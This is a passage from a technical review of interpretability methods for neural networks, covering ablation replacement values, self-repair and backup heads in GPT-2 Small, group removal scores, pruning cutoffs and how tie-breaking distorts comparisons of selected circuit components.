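The fitted constant keeps the damaged model closest to the intact one over all ten inputs. Its error of 0.96 is the smallest possible without information about which kind of input is present. The larger errors in the other rows come partly from the replacement value. In this example, A and B never take the values 0.6 or 0.3, so even the best constant puts the model in an unfamiliar state.

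### How far the choice moves a result

Li and Janson call their method optimal ablation. It replaces the part's value with the constant a* that minimises the average divergence between the damaged network's predictions and the intact network's:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of ℓ(network with the part set to a, intact network)

A replacement that carries no information about the current input is either a constant or a random draw from a set of constants. The average loss over random draws can't be lower than the loss from the best single constant, a*. So if another method increases the loss more than a* does, the extra increase is not due to lost information, because a* also removes all information about the input.

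In practice, optimal ablation starts with the mean as the replacement constant and improves it by gradient descent. For the median attention head or feed-forward block in GPT-2 Small, tested on the indirect-object task, it did 33.0% as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 11.1% as much as zero ablation. By this measure, nearly nine-tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component came from using zero as the replacement value.

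Zero ablation changes the ranking of components as well as inflating their scores. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with the one they got from matched sentences containing different names. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean ablation and for resampling, and 0.590 for zero ablation. The matched-sentence ranking is not ground truth for GPT-2, but a correlation of 0.59 means that two researchers with the same model, task and scoring rule could choose rather different components if one used zero ablation and the other used matched sentences.

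Optimal ablation makes the removal test stricter. If a behaviour fails even with the most favourable constant, the part's information mattered. Optimal ablation is less clearly an improvement for the keep-only test, in which constants replace most of the network. With 1,000 edges kept, the best circuits that Li and Janson found under optimal ablation diverged from the full model 32% less than those under matched-sentence replacement and 88% less than those under resampling. They take this as evidence that small circuits explain more of the behaviour than people had thought. But some of the gain may come from the constants, which they trained on the task and which can supply whatever its examples have in common. The method is also hard to combine with ACDC or EAP, because the best constant for one part depends on which other parts are missing, and refitting the constants for every candidate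 circuit would take too long.

Miller and colleagues found that results for a complete circuit can vary just as much. They re-tested the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) had worked out by hand in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They measured the gap between the scores of the right and wrong names, as a percentage of the full model's gap. The original team had replaced every head outside the circuit with its mean and recovered 87%. When Miller and colleagues replaced edges instead of whole heads, the figure rose substantially, and the version closest to the original hypothesis had a median well above 100%. Resampling gave lower figures than using the mean, and ignoring word positions lowered them further. Across the combinations, results ranged from below 0%, where the circuit scores the wrong name higher, to above 100%.

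The percentage of the full model's gap that a circuit recovers also depends on whether the gaps are averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's gap is 4 on one sentence and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's gaps are 3 and 0.3. Averaging the gaps first gives 1.65 / 2.05, or 80%. Averaging the two sentences' percentages, 75% and 300%, gives 188%. Miller and colleagues saw the same inflation on the real task, where a few sentences had percentages in the tens of thousands. Percentages also varied widely across ordinary sentences, so a circuit that matches the model on average may match it poorly on many individual examples.

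A claim that part of a network is necessary is incomplete unless it includes the replacement value, because the correct circuit can depend on that value. Miller and colleagues showed this on a tiny transformer whose weights came from a written program, so its algorithm was known exactly. At each position in a text, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Resampling replaces that information with an identical copy and does no harm, whereas zeroing destroys it, so the edge belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling. In earlier work, three automatic search methods had appeared to fail on this model because the researchers searched with resampling but scored the results against the zero-ablation circuit. All three methods scored perfectly when the results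 were compared with the resampling circuit.

### A formula for the constant

Fitting a constant by gradient descent for every part is expensive. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, derives an approximate constant directly. On example s, let a_s be the unit's activation, g_s the slope of the loss with respect to it, and h_s the curvature. Replacing a_s by c changes the loss by roughly

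g_s × (c − a_s) + ½ × h_s × (c − a_s)²

Summing over the examples and setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives

c* = (sum of h_s × a_s − sum of g_s) / (sum of h_s)

If the slopes are all zero and the curvature is the same on every example, c* is the ordinary mean of the activations. Otherwise it is weighted towards the activations on examples where the loss is most sensitive. For example, if two examples have activations of 1 and 0, curvatures of 3 and 1, and zero slopes, the mean is 0.5 but c* is 0.75. The constant adds no computation when the smaller network runs, because one can delete the unit and add c* times its outgoing weights to the next layer's biases.

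Asiaee also shows that a score can depend on how a network's weights are scaled, even when the scaling doesn't affect what the network computes. If a unit outputs positive sums unchanged and zero otherwise, multiplying its incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's output the same but makes the variance of the unit's activation 100 times as large. When Asiaee rescaled units at random like this, a pruning method that ranks units by variance kept sets whose overlap (shared units divided by units in either set) was 0.35, about what chance would give. Multiplying the variance by the squared size of the outgoing weights cancels the rescaling, and that score kept exactly the same units every time. Researchers can run this check on a new scoring rule before trusting its rankings.

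The accuracy results are less informative for a study of behaviour. When Asiaee pruned the last block of an image classifier and retrained it, every method, including random pruning, came within 0.7 percentage points of the original 84.62% accuracy. Retraining repairs the damage from a poorly chosen replacement constant, but a researcher who wants to explain the original network cannot retrain it.

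The formula is also local, so constants that work for each unit alone can fail together, as the three-unit example shows. If the loss is the squared change in the evidence for T over the same ten inputs, the curvature is zero where A and B are both 1, because the evidence is flat there. Only the inputs where both are 0 have any curvature, so c* is 0 for both units. Replacing either unit alone with its constant changes nothing on any of the ten inputs, but replacing both lowers the evidence by 2 units on six of them.

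### Backups in the indirect-object task

The indirect-object circuit contains something close to the duplicates A and B. Wang and colleagues found "name mover" heads that copy the right name to the output, as well as backup heads. The backup heads do not normally copy the name, but they take over when the researchers knock out the regular name movers.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how well the backups work. In intact GPT-2 Small, the gap between the scores of the right and wrong names was 2.57. Removing the three main name movers changed it by only 0.28. Removing them along with the eight known backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of all eleven heads' individual effects. The name movers produce the behaviour when the model runs normally, so the small change from removing them alone understates their importance.

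Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair, and it occurs in more than one task. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied how language models recall facts and found that when they disabled one attention layer, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and so encourages a network to develop backups. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads in models of several families and sizes, using text from the full range of the training data. They found self-repair there too, but it was incomplete and noisy, and sometimes it more than replaced what the head had originally contributed. Its size also varied greatly from one prompt to the next, so a fixed correction to removal scores would not work.

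Gong and colleagues prove that scores computed from the intact model cannot always distinguish a backup from an irrelevant unit. They construct a model containing an irrelevant unit and a backup that is completely inactive until a certain other part fails. Both units have the same activation and slope, and removing either one alone has no effect, so any score that uses only this information must give them the same value. Backups in real models may be easier to detect. On the indirect-object task, the best intact-model score that Gong and colleagues tried ranked a known backup above another head about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

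### Parts that push against each other

Removing one part at a time also misleads when parts cancel each other out. Suppose an early head adds 1 to the evidence for an answer, and a later unit responds to that signal by subtracting 0.8 of it. If a researcher removes the head, the later unit has nothing to subtract, so the evidence falls by only 0.2 and the head seems to have a fifth of its real strength. Removing the later unit raises the evidence by 0.8, four times the change from removing the head.

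Language models contain many components that counteract others. Wang and colleagues found "negative name movers", which push against the correct name, and speculated that they limit the penalty for confident mistakes. McGrath and colleagues found that late feed-forward layers lower the score of whichever token is ranked first. Rushing and Nanda traced part of self-repair to late neurons that oppose an earlier head and do so less when it is removed. They traced another part to normalisation, which rescales the combined signal to a standard size, so removing one contribution enlarges the rest.

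Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair is mostly opposition of this kind. In their view the compensating parts don't switch on in response to damage. They were already pushing against the signal in the intact model, and removing the signal's source removes what they were pushing against. To test this, the team needed to turn the signal down gradually instead of deleting it. They asked four language models whether factual statements were true or false. In each model they found one or two "core" neurons that carried between 53% and 57% of the verdict. They paired every true statement with a false one that was otherwise identical, and expressed any replacement value v for a core neuron as a dose:

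λ = 2 × (m − v) / Δ

Here m is the midpoint of the neuron's activations on the two statements, and Δ is its activation on the partner statement minus its activation on the current one. A dose of +1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its activation on the partner statement.

On this scale, zero ablation can reverse or strengthen a neuron's signal instead of removing it. If a neuron has an activation of 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, the midpoint is 2. Setting the activation to zero gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, which replaces the "true" signal with a "false" signal twice as strong as normal. On the false statement the dose is +2, which doubles the "false" signal already there. Replacing the activation with its mean gives a dose of about 0 on average, but the dose for an individual pair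 can still be large when the neuron barely distinguishes the two statements.

Ahmad and colleagues found that the contributions of compensating parts changed roughly linearly with the dose. If these parts responded only to a failure, their contributions should have stayed flat until the dose fell below some level and then risen. Of 81 neurons and other directions downstream of the core, 68 had a contribution that changed reliably with the dose. In 52 of these it rose as the core's signal fell, and in the other 16 it moved in the same direction as the signal. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at doses in between fairly well. On the indirect-object task, seven of the ten heads that the team could test showed the same roughly linear pattern, and all seven opposed the signal.

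This fits the evidence better than the idea of idle backups, at least for the true-or-false task, although the evidence covers only one answer word and parts that the team selected because their output was recognisably about truth or falsity. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes a mixture of the two processes. In Pythia-410M, a small language model, ten heads that retrieve earlier text were removed one after another. The backup heads then contributed more, and the heads that suppress copying weakened until they had almost no suppressing effect.

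The main consequence for pruning is that a part's score can change sign. A part that is kept because it opposes the behaviour in the intact model may start to support it once pruning has weakened the signal it was opposing.

### Three edges in GPT-2 Small

*All Circuits Lead to Rome*, which also reports nearly separate circuits for a single task, gives an especially clear example of a joint effect. Its search for the smallest circuit for the indirect-object task ended with a chain of three edges: from the input to the first feed-forward block, from that block to a head in one of the last layers, and from that head to the output. The researchers then removed these edges from the full GPT-2 Small by setting the values they carried to zero, and left everything else running.

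| Edges removed from the full model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100.0% |
| Input to first block | 99.9% |
| First block to head | 99.9% |
| Head to output | 99.8% |
| Any two of the three | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

Ranking edges by the effect of removing each one alone would put all three near the bottom, with scores of 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points. Removing any two of them causes a drop of more than 68 points, and also removing the third makes no further difference.

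These edges are links in one chain, so cutting any one of them already breaks it. Simple duplication therefore does not explain the pattern, since A and B can stand in for each other only because they work side by side. The damage from a second cut must come from elsewhere, such as other routes through the same block and head, or a constant signal that the remaining edges still carried. The final accuracy of 31% is also suspicious, because a model that had only lost the information about which name to choose would be right about half the time. This one picks the wrong name in about two sentences out of three, so some of the collapse is probably spoofing caused by the zeros. Repeating the test with mean or resampled values would show how much.

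Accuracy can also miss the effect of a single removal. It changes only when the wrong name overtakes the right one, so a removal could halve the gap between the names on every sentence and leave accuracy at 100%. Gong and colleagues could see the small effect of removing the name movers because they measured the gap itself.

### Removing groups, averaging and rescoring

The direct remedy is to remove parts together. In the three-unit example, removing both A and B causes the loss of 2 that doesn't appear when either is removed alone. But there can be too many groups to test. GPT-2 Small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Testing every pair of heads is feasible on a small model, but testing every pair among billions of weights is not. Testing pairs would also miss a behaviour that any one of three parts can support.

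Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, met the problem with learned features. When they replaced features one at a time, most replacements had no effect at all. Only about 185 features in one model and 255 in another had a non-zero score on average, so beyond the first 200 or so the ranking was no better than random. Their remedy tests pairs only where a decision is close. For each feature near the cut-off, they sample eight features that are safely above it and compute

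synergy = effect of both − effect of the first − effect of the second

where an effect is how much of the behaviour the features restore. A feature that detects words beginning with J had a synergy of +0.156 with one that detects given names, since each made the other more useful. With a feature for the name Jacob, its synergy was −0.375, a sign that the two overlap.

Chen and colleagues raise a feature's rank for positive synergy and ignore negative synergy. With a limit of 50 features, this reduced the divergence from one full model from 1.33 to 1.22, about as much as allowing 25 more features did. With 200 features it made no difference. The method is better at finding features that work together than features that duplicate each other. In the three-unit example, A and B each restore 2 units of evidence alone and still only 2 together, so their synergy is −2 and the method would ignore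 it. The same pair has an interaction of +2 when measured by removal, because removing both loses 2 units and removing either one loses none. The sign of an interaction can therefore depend on whether the researchers added parts or removed them, and readers need to know which they did to interpret a table of synergies.

Shapley values give A and B the credit that single removals miss, but they take a lot of compute. Each random order of GPT-2's heads needs up to 144 runs through the scoring set, and a stable average needs many orders. Shapley values also divide credit among duplicates, so each duplicate scores lower as their number grows. If the three-unit example had ten copies of A instead of two, the first copy added would contribute 2 and the others nothing, so each would score 0.2 on average. C would rank above all of them with 0.5. Shapley values can therefore hide a function that many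 units support, though less completely than single removals do.

A cheaper approach is to remove a group that one already suspects and score everything else again. Gong and colleagues call this conditional co-ablation. For a candidate part u and a removed group S, the score is

growth(u) = size of u's effect with S removed − size of u's effect with S present

In the three-unit example, let S be A alone. Removing A raises B's effect from 0 to 2 and leaves C's at 0.5, so B's growth is 2 and C's is 0. The subtraction screens out parts such as C that were already important before the removal. Each candidate needs two runs, so the number of runs rises in proportion to the number of candidates. The score still includes interactions of every order between the candidate and the removed group.

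With the three name movers as S, this score ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time. Scores computed only after the removal, without the subtraction, reached at most 77%. Gong and colleagues also repeated the procedure with 16 other sets of three heads whose removal did similar overall damage. The figure for those sets was 40%, so the score was responding to the loss of the name movers in particular and not to damage in general. When the team removed the name movers and held the selected heads at their normal outputs, the gap between the names shrank sharply, which is good evidence that the repair depends on the selected heads.

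Despite the 94%, the top of the list mixed backups with other heads. Only eight of the 141 candidates were backups, and average precision, which measures how pure the top of a ranking is, was 0.557 out of 1. The score also measures the size of an effect but not its direction, so a head whose interference grows would rank alongside one whose help grows. Because someone has to supply S, the method can complete a circuit that is already partly known but can't start one for a behaviour that nobody has studied.

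Rescoring after each removal needs no starting group. One removes the top-ranked part, recomputes all the scores and repeats. In the three-unit example, C ranks first with a score of 0.5. With C gone, A and B still score 0, so the choice between them is arbitrary. Once A is gone, B scores 2. The procedure reveals the dependence on the pair, but it assigns all of that importance to whichever duplicate is removed later, and the later scores describe an already damaged network. The amount of computation depends on the rule. Selecting 1,000 weights one at a time with gradients would take 1,000 passes over the scoring examples instead of one. Removing them in ten batches of 100 would take ten passes but would not detect duplicates within a batch.

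### Removing many weights at once

Shapira and colleagues did not rescore. In their study of how models give in to users' mistakes, they computed first-order scores on the original model, selected 1,000 weights and zeroed them all together. At first order, the predicted effect of removing a set is just the sum of its members' scores. The second-order expansion shows what the sum omits:

change in loss ≈ sum of scores + ½ × (sum of w² × H_ww) + ½ × (sum over w ≠ v of w × v × H_wv)

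H_ww is the curvature along a single weight, and H_wv measures how changing one weight alters the slope along another. A set of 1,000 weights has 1,000 curvature terms but 499,500 distinct pairs, so small interactions can add up.

Two small examples show how the interaction between weights can add to their separate effects or cancel them. If the loss is (w + v − 2)² and both weights are 1, both slopes are zero, so the first-order estimate predicts no change from removing both weights. The loss actually rises by 4, with 2 coming from the curvature terms and 2 from the interaction. If the loss is (w − v)² instead, removing either weight alone raises it by 1, but removing both leaves it unchanged because the interaction cancels the two curvature terms.

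Shapira and colleagues point out that these terms are not necessarily negligible when the set is a tiny fraction of the model, such as 1,000 weights out of billions. A few weights can lie exactly along the direction in which the loss curves most steeply. Sparsity helps most when there are few steep directions and each is spread over a great many weights, so that any small selection covers only a small part of them. Whether this is true of a particular model and behaviour is an empirical question. One direct check is to compare the sum of the scores with the loss after the joint removal. A large gap means that the individual scores are a poor guide to the set's effect, though close agreement could still hide errors that cancel.

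Even the second-order terms describe the loss only close to the original weights, so they miss a joint effect like that of A and B, which appears only after a large change. They also miss a backup that is inactive until its partner is removed. This makes the list of weights less reliable, but not the removal effects, which Shapira and colleagues measured directly. Some of the 1,000 weights may contribute nothing once the others are gone, and weights that would have taken over the behaviour may have had scores near zero and stayed in the model.

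## From ranking to subnetwork: thresholds and ties

Importance scores rank the parts of a network but do not determine how many belong in the subnetwork, so the researcher has to choose a cutoff. If several parts are tied at the cutoff, something else determines which ones are included, often only the order in which the software stores them.

### Where to cut

The simplest rule is to take a fixed number of parts. Shapira and colleagues excluded the weights with the highest preservation scores and took the top 1,000 of the rest. Removing the same number of weights for every behaviour makes the effects easier to compare, but there is no particular reason to think any behaviour uses 1,000 weights.

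Orgad and colleagues take the top fraction q of weights for the harmful behaviour, exclude any that are also in the top fraction p for ordinary tasks, and prune the rest. If q corresponds to 1,000 weights and 400 of them are also in the top fraction p, they prune 600. They therefore prune fewer weights for a behaviour that shares more of them with ordinary tasks, so a weaker effect may just reflect the smaller number pruned.

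A score cutoff keeps every part above a chosen value. ACDC uses one, although its result also depends on the order in which it visits the edges. A strict cutoff can discard parts that matter only in combination. Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, found this in the indirect-object task on GPT-2 Small. In this task, certain heads stop the name movers from copying the repeated name. When EAP was set to discard about 94% of the edges, it lost some of these heads because their individual scores were low. Gu and colleagues then used EAP only for a looser first cut and trained masks on what remained, which kept all four of the heads they were looking for. The two-step method took 1,579 seconds, compared with 2,921 for training masks on the whole model, but was slightly less accurate (0.759 against 0.772).

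The last option is to take the smallest set that keeps the loss within a budget τ. Sheng and Fu do this with transformers that write steps of mathematical proofs. They rank the components, keep only the top k for various values of k, and choose

k* = the smallest tested k for which the loss with only the top k parts is at most τ

This links the size of the circuit to how well it works. It does not find the smallest circuit overall, since it considers only sets from the top of one ranking. There may also be no tested set that meets the budget.

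### Ranking across the network or within each matrix

Scores from different parts of a network may not be on the same scale. Shapira and colleagues therefore convert each weight's score to a percentile rank among the remaining candidates in its own matrix. Choosing the highest percentiles takes about the same fraction of candidates from every matrix. If most of the weights behind a behaviour are in two or three matrices, this rule will miss many of them and select weights from other matrices instead.

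Ranking the raw scores across the whole network has the opposite problem, because one layer can dominate. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026), a study of pruning in networks that detect attacks on connected devices, describes how both rules can fail in compression. Removing the smallest weights across the whole network can delete an entire layer, while removing the same fraction from every layer may leave the smallest layer with only a handful of weights.

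Some gradient-based scores provably add up to the same total in every layer, so the smallest layer has the highest average score per weight and should dominate the ranking. If one layer has 100 weights and another has 10,000, the average score is 100 times as high in the first. Compression removes the lowest-scoring weights, so it would tend to spare the smaller layer, but a behaviour study removes the highest-scoring ones and could remove that layer entirely. The argument changes for networks with normalisation layers, such as transformers, so the practical check is to count how many of the selected parts come from each layer.

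*Layer-adaptive sparsity for the Magnitude-based Pruning* (2020) offers a compromise, which is to rescale the scores within each layer and then rank everything together:

score(w) = w² / (sum of squares of w and all larger weights in its layer)

Weights of 3, 2 and 1 score 9/9, 4/13 and 1/14, or 1, 0.31 and 0.07. A layer with weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 gets exactly the same scores, although a ranking by size would put all three below every weight in the first layer. The largest weight in every layer scores 1, so pruning keeps at least one weight per layer. But the rule needs an arbitrary order for weights of equal size. If a layer has only two weights, both equal to 2, they score 4/8 and 4/4, or 0.5 and 1, and the final scores don't show that the weights were tied.

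### One cutoff or a whole curve

Either of two rankings can look better, depending on the single cutoff used to compare them. In the three-unit example, exact removal ranks C first, while Shapley values rank A and B above C. Removing units in each ranking's order leaves the following evidence for T.

| Units removed | Exact-removal order (C, A, B) | Shapley order (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
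| 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who removed only one unit would conclude that exact removal had identified the more important one, but after two removals the Shapley ranking looks much better.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods of finding circuits, therefore test circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the network's edges upwards. For each size, they replace everything outside the circuit with its values on a corrupted input and compute

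f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty))

Here m is the score of the right answer minus the score of the answer that would be right for the corrupted input, and "empty" means that every part has its corrupted value. A circuit with f = 1 has the same m as the full model.

They summarise the curve of f against size in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. It can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out parts that suppress the answer. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, so values of f above 1 also increase it, and 0 is best.

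Both areas depend very little on results for very small circuits. Size runs from 0 to 1, so circuits with under 1% of the edges cover a hundredth of the range. If a method recovered nothing at those sizes, its CMD would worsen by only about 0.01. People have the best chance of understanding circuits this small, so it's worth plotting the curve as well as reporting its area.

In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), the size at which one compares two methods makes a large difference. The method there removes edges gradually and retrains the model between cuts. At final sizes of 16 edges or fewer, accuracy was 0.965 with gradual cutting, 0.450 when the researchers reached the same size in five cuts, and 0.026 when they did it in one. Above 200 edges, the five-cut version did as well as the gradual one. (Because of the retraining, these circuits describe the retrained model and not the original.)

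Sheng and Fu's results also depend on the threshold. They compared networks trained earlier on simple proofs, on proofs that combine several rules, or on both. With a loss budget of 0.04, the networks trained on both had the largest circuits. At budgets of 0.08 and above, the networks trained only on simple proofs had the largest. This change appeared on both versions of the training data and with both of their representations of attention heads, but the circuits varied in quality.

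| Loss budget | Circuits that met the budget | Average share of components kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 29.9% | 36.2% |
| 0.08 | 62.7% | 27.6% |
| 0.12 | 71.1% | 24.6% |
| 0.16 | 73.8% | 24.0% |
| 0.20 | 76.3% | 23.6% |

When no tested circuit met the loss budget, Sheng and Fu used the one with the lowest loss. This happened in seven cases out of ten at a budget of 0.04, so the 0.04 row mostly compares circuits that exceeded the budget by unknown amounts. A study that uses a loss budget should report how often its circuits meet it.

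### Choosing the cutoff on separate data

Trying many cutoffs also makes it easy to report the luckiest one. Suppose nine cutoffs are equally good, and each accuracy has a random error of about 4 percentage points, which is typical for an accuracy near 90% on 50 questions. If the errors are independent, the best of the nine will look about 6 points better than it is. The inflation is smaller, but still present, when all nine cutoffs are tested on the same questions, because their errors tend to be correlated.

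The solution is to compute the scores on one set of examples, choose the cutoff on a second and report the result on a third. Mueller and colleagues provide these three sets, along with a private test set that researchers can use only by uploading their circuits. For the indirect-object task, the private sentences contain names and objects that do not appear in the public training or test data.

### Where ties come from

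In the three-unit example, choosing the top two units by exact removal means choosing C, which scores 0.5, and then breaking a tie between A and B, which both score 0. The tie-break changes which units are in the subnetwork but not the result of the removal test, because removing C and either duplicate leaves 2 units of evidence.

The tie does affect comparisons between lists. If two researchers each break it at random, they choose the same pair half the time, for an overlap of 1. Otherwise they share only C out of three units, for an overlap of 1/3, so the average is 2/3. If both break the tie alphabetically, the overlap is always 1, and the selection looks perfectly reproducible.

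Exact ties are common in real networks. Scores that count something, such as the number of connections through a head, are whole numbers, so many heads will share a value. Units that are inactive or at their limit on every scoring example get a gradient score of zero. Chen and colleagues found about 185 features with non-zero scores in one model, so a researcher who took the top 300 would fill about 115 places with features tied at zero. Learned masks create ties by design, since most gates end up at 0 or 1. Percentile ranks within each matrix can also create ties. If 300 matrices have equal numbers of candidates, taking 1,000 weights means taking the top three from each and then choosing 100 from the 300 tied in fourth place.

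Low numerical precision produces ties between scores that differ. Many models run in a 16-bit format called BF16, which represents numbers between 1 and 2 in steps of about 0.008, so 1.001 and 1.003 both become 1. Yang, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval*, measured the effect on models that rank documents by relevance to a query. One model scored 75.04 out of 100 when ties followed the order of the data file, but averaged 68.38 over all possible orders. The gap between the best and worst orders averaged 25.59 points. Relevant documents probably tended to come earlier in the file, which would explain the higher score. File order also put this model ahead of a rival that was better on average. Computing only the final scoring step in 32 bits reduced the gap between the best and worst orders to 1.13 points.

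The same precaution can help with importance scores if the extra precision is added before rounding. It doesn't help with a saturated unit, whose score is zero at any precision.

Software usually breaks ties without reporting them. When two values are equal, JAX's function for returning the k largest values and TensorFlow's *tf.raw_ops.TopK* both put the one with the lower index first. With PyTorch's *torch.topk*, the choice among tied elements can vary from one call to the next. NVIDIA's GPU routine *Top-K* does not currently guarantee which tied elements it returns. In every case, the user gets a list of k parts that doesn't show whether the first part left out had the same score as the last one included.

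Breaking ties by index order favours heads in the earliest layers, because heads are normally numbered layer by layer. It also favours the same heads in any two networks with the same numbering, whatever those heads do.

### Ten heads out of 1,024

Sheng and Fu show how large this effect can be. Their networks write proof steps in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Each input lists known facts and a goal, and the network has to write the next command. For example, it might get proofs of p, q and an irrelevant d, and have to prove "(p and q) or r". Four of the nine proof types need a single rule, and the other five combine rules. Names and irrelevant facts vary at random while the rules stay fixed, so differences between circuits can't come from a change in the task.

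The main network has 8 layers of 128 heads each (1,024 in total) and about 416 million weights. Sheng and Fu compared a dense version, whose weights were all free to vary, with a sparse version, in which training kept 75% of the weights at zero. Both had gone through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct outputs. On average, dense networks of this kind solved about 94% of test problems and sparse ones about 97%. For each circuit, they counted the connections running through every head and took the ten heads with the highest counts. They then measured how much these sets of ten overlapped between the two networks, using 16 pairs of circuits from examples that both networks solved and 16 pairs from near misses.

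| What they compared | Both correct | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten heads, ties broken by index order | 0.666 | 0.554 |
| Top ten heads, ties broken at random | 0.028 | 0.027 |
| Top ten groups of connections | 0.163 | 0.142 |
| Random groups of connections, weighted by score | 0.155 | 0.137 |

An overlap of 0.666 means the two lists share about eight heads out of ten. With random tie-breaking, they share about one head in every two comparisons. The circuits and scores were the same in both cases, so nearly all of the agreement came from breaking ties by head number.

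Two random sets of ten heads from 1,024 share about 0.1 heads on average (100/1,024). Most pairs share none, and a pair that shares one has an overlap of 1/19, so the average overlap expected by chance is about 0.005. If both lists are instead drawn at random from the same 50 tied heads, they share two heads on average, and sharing two gives an overlap of 2/18, or 0.11. Sheng and Fu's figure of 0.028 is about what two random draws of ten from a shared pool of 190 heads would produce. The counts therefore narrow down the heads somewhat, but to far more than ten.

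A standard significance test did not reveal the problem. Sheng and Fu also compared the overlap of 0.666 with the average overlap of random sets, 0.199, and found p < 0.001. They drew the random sets from the 31 heads that appeared in at least one observed top ten, a pool that index order had already shaped. The test could show only that the two lists agreed more than random draws from that pool would, not why they agreed.

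The choice of baseline also matters for the groups of connections, which Sheng and Fu define by layer, by the types of component they join, and by whether those components also appear in the circuits for simpler proofs. The overlap of 0.163 looks slightly better than chance when the baseline draws groups with equal probability (0.126, p = 0.04), but not when it draws them in proportion to their scores (0.155, p = 0.32). Dense networks did overlap with networks at other levels of sparsity by more than this second baseline. For example, their overlap with networks that had half the weights at zero was 0.326, compared with a baseline of 0.186.

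High overlap can be close to chance too. When Sheng and Fu extracted circuits twice from the same 75%-sparse network, the top ten groups overlapped by about 0.80, but random sets of the same size overlapped by up to 0.77. Chance overlap is high when there are few candidates. With only twelve candidates, two random selections of ten overlap by 0.72 on average.

### A comparison without ties

Sheng and Fu then scored individual weights with a version of integrated gradients, on another pair of networks, one dense and one 75% sparse. They ran the networks in BF16 but added up the scores in 32 bits. A head's score was the sum of the absolute scores of its weights. None of the 18 rankings (nine tasks on two networks) had a tie at tenth place.

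The average overlap between the two networks' top ten heads was 0.00585, against 0.00534 for random sets. Two networks that shared one head on one of the nine tasks and none on the other eight would average 0.00585. The top ten individual weights never overlapped, but random sets of ten drawn from hundreds of millions of weights almost never do either.

The scores still identified weights that mattered. Sheng and Fu set the 10,000 highest-ranked weights to zero and compared the loss with the average of three random controls that each removed the same number of non-zero weights from each matrix. Removing the top weights raised the loss more than the controls did in 16 of the 18 cases. In the two exceptions, both on the longest type of combined proof, removing them lowered the loss, which is a known risk of ranking by absolute score. On the dense network, the loss rose by less than 0.01 in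 five of the eight successes, but by 1.21 on one task. On the sparse network, it rose by more than 0.04 in all eight.

Two networks can therefore have top-ranked heads that overlap only by chance, even though removing the top-ranked weights in each causes most of the harm. The low overlap is weak evidence that the networks work differently. Swapping two heads within a layer, along with all their weights, doesn't change what the network computes. Training is therefore unlikely to give the fifth head in a layer the same job in both networks, and identical mechanisms could easily have different head numbers. By this reasoning, the original overlap of 0.666 should have looked suspiciously high. The comparison of connection groups avoids the problem because it ignores head numbers.

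Sheng and Fu also ablated all 1,024 heads one at a time. The connection counts had selected ten heads for each of nine tasks. Of those 90 selections, 31 in the dense network and 46 in the sparse one were among the 100 heads with the largest effects on the task, compared with about 9 expected by chance. The counts therefore carry some information about importance. But part of the overlap may come from which layers the heads are in, since the selected heads are concentrated in a few layers.

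### Dealing with ties

A paper should at least report its rule for breaking ties and how many parts were tied at the cut. A reader who sees "Seven heads scored above the cut, and three more came from 40 with equal scores" knows that each of those 40 had a 3 in 40 chance of selection and that no conclusion should depend on which three were chosen.

A researcher can also repeat the selection with the tied parts in many random orders and average the results. Yang and colleagues report the best and worst possible outcomes alongside the average, which shows how much the ties could matter. In a removal test, the researcher would remove each of several versions of the subnetwork in turn. If every removal does the same damage, as in the three-unit example, the result doesn't depend on how the ties were broken, even though the list of parts does.

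Another option is to include or exclude each tied group as a whole. In the three-unit example, that means selecting C alone or all three units. The result no longer depends on chance, but the researcher can't control the subnetwork's exact size, and a group of several hundred tied heads may be too large to be worth selecting.

Near-ties should be checked with a bootstrap, which means resampling the scoring set with replacement to its original size, recomputing the scores, and repeating this many times. A part that makes the top ten in 95% of the rankings is a much safer choice than one that makes it in 40%. Exact ties can make this check misleading. If two parts, A and B, score 0 in every resample and ties are broken by index order, A is chosen over B every time and appears perfectly stable. Breaking ties at random within each resample avoids this.

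The ordinary bootstrap is also overconfident when the underlying scores are equal or nearly equal. *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking* (2009) recommends drawing samples smaller than the original. In a ranking of schools, this made the intervals for each school's position 58% wider on average, and the widest covered 81% of the possible positions. *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (2024), which applies its method to political parties, instead bootstraps the differences between scores and uses them to calculate a range of possible ranks. With large samples, this method is valid however many scores are tied. If the data can't separate the eighth head from the fortieth, the range of ranks for each will reflect that.

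### Better selection in the 2025 shared task

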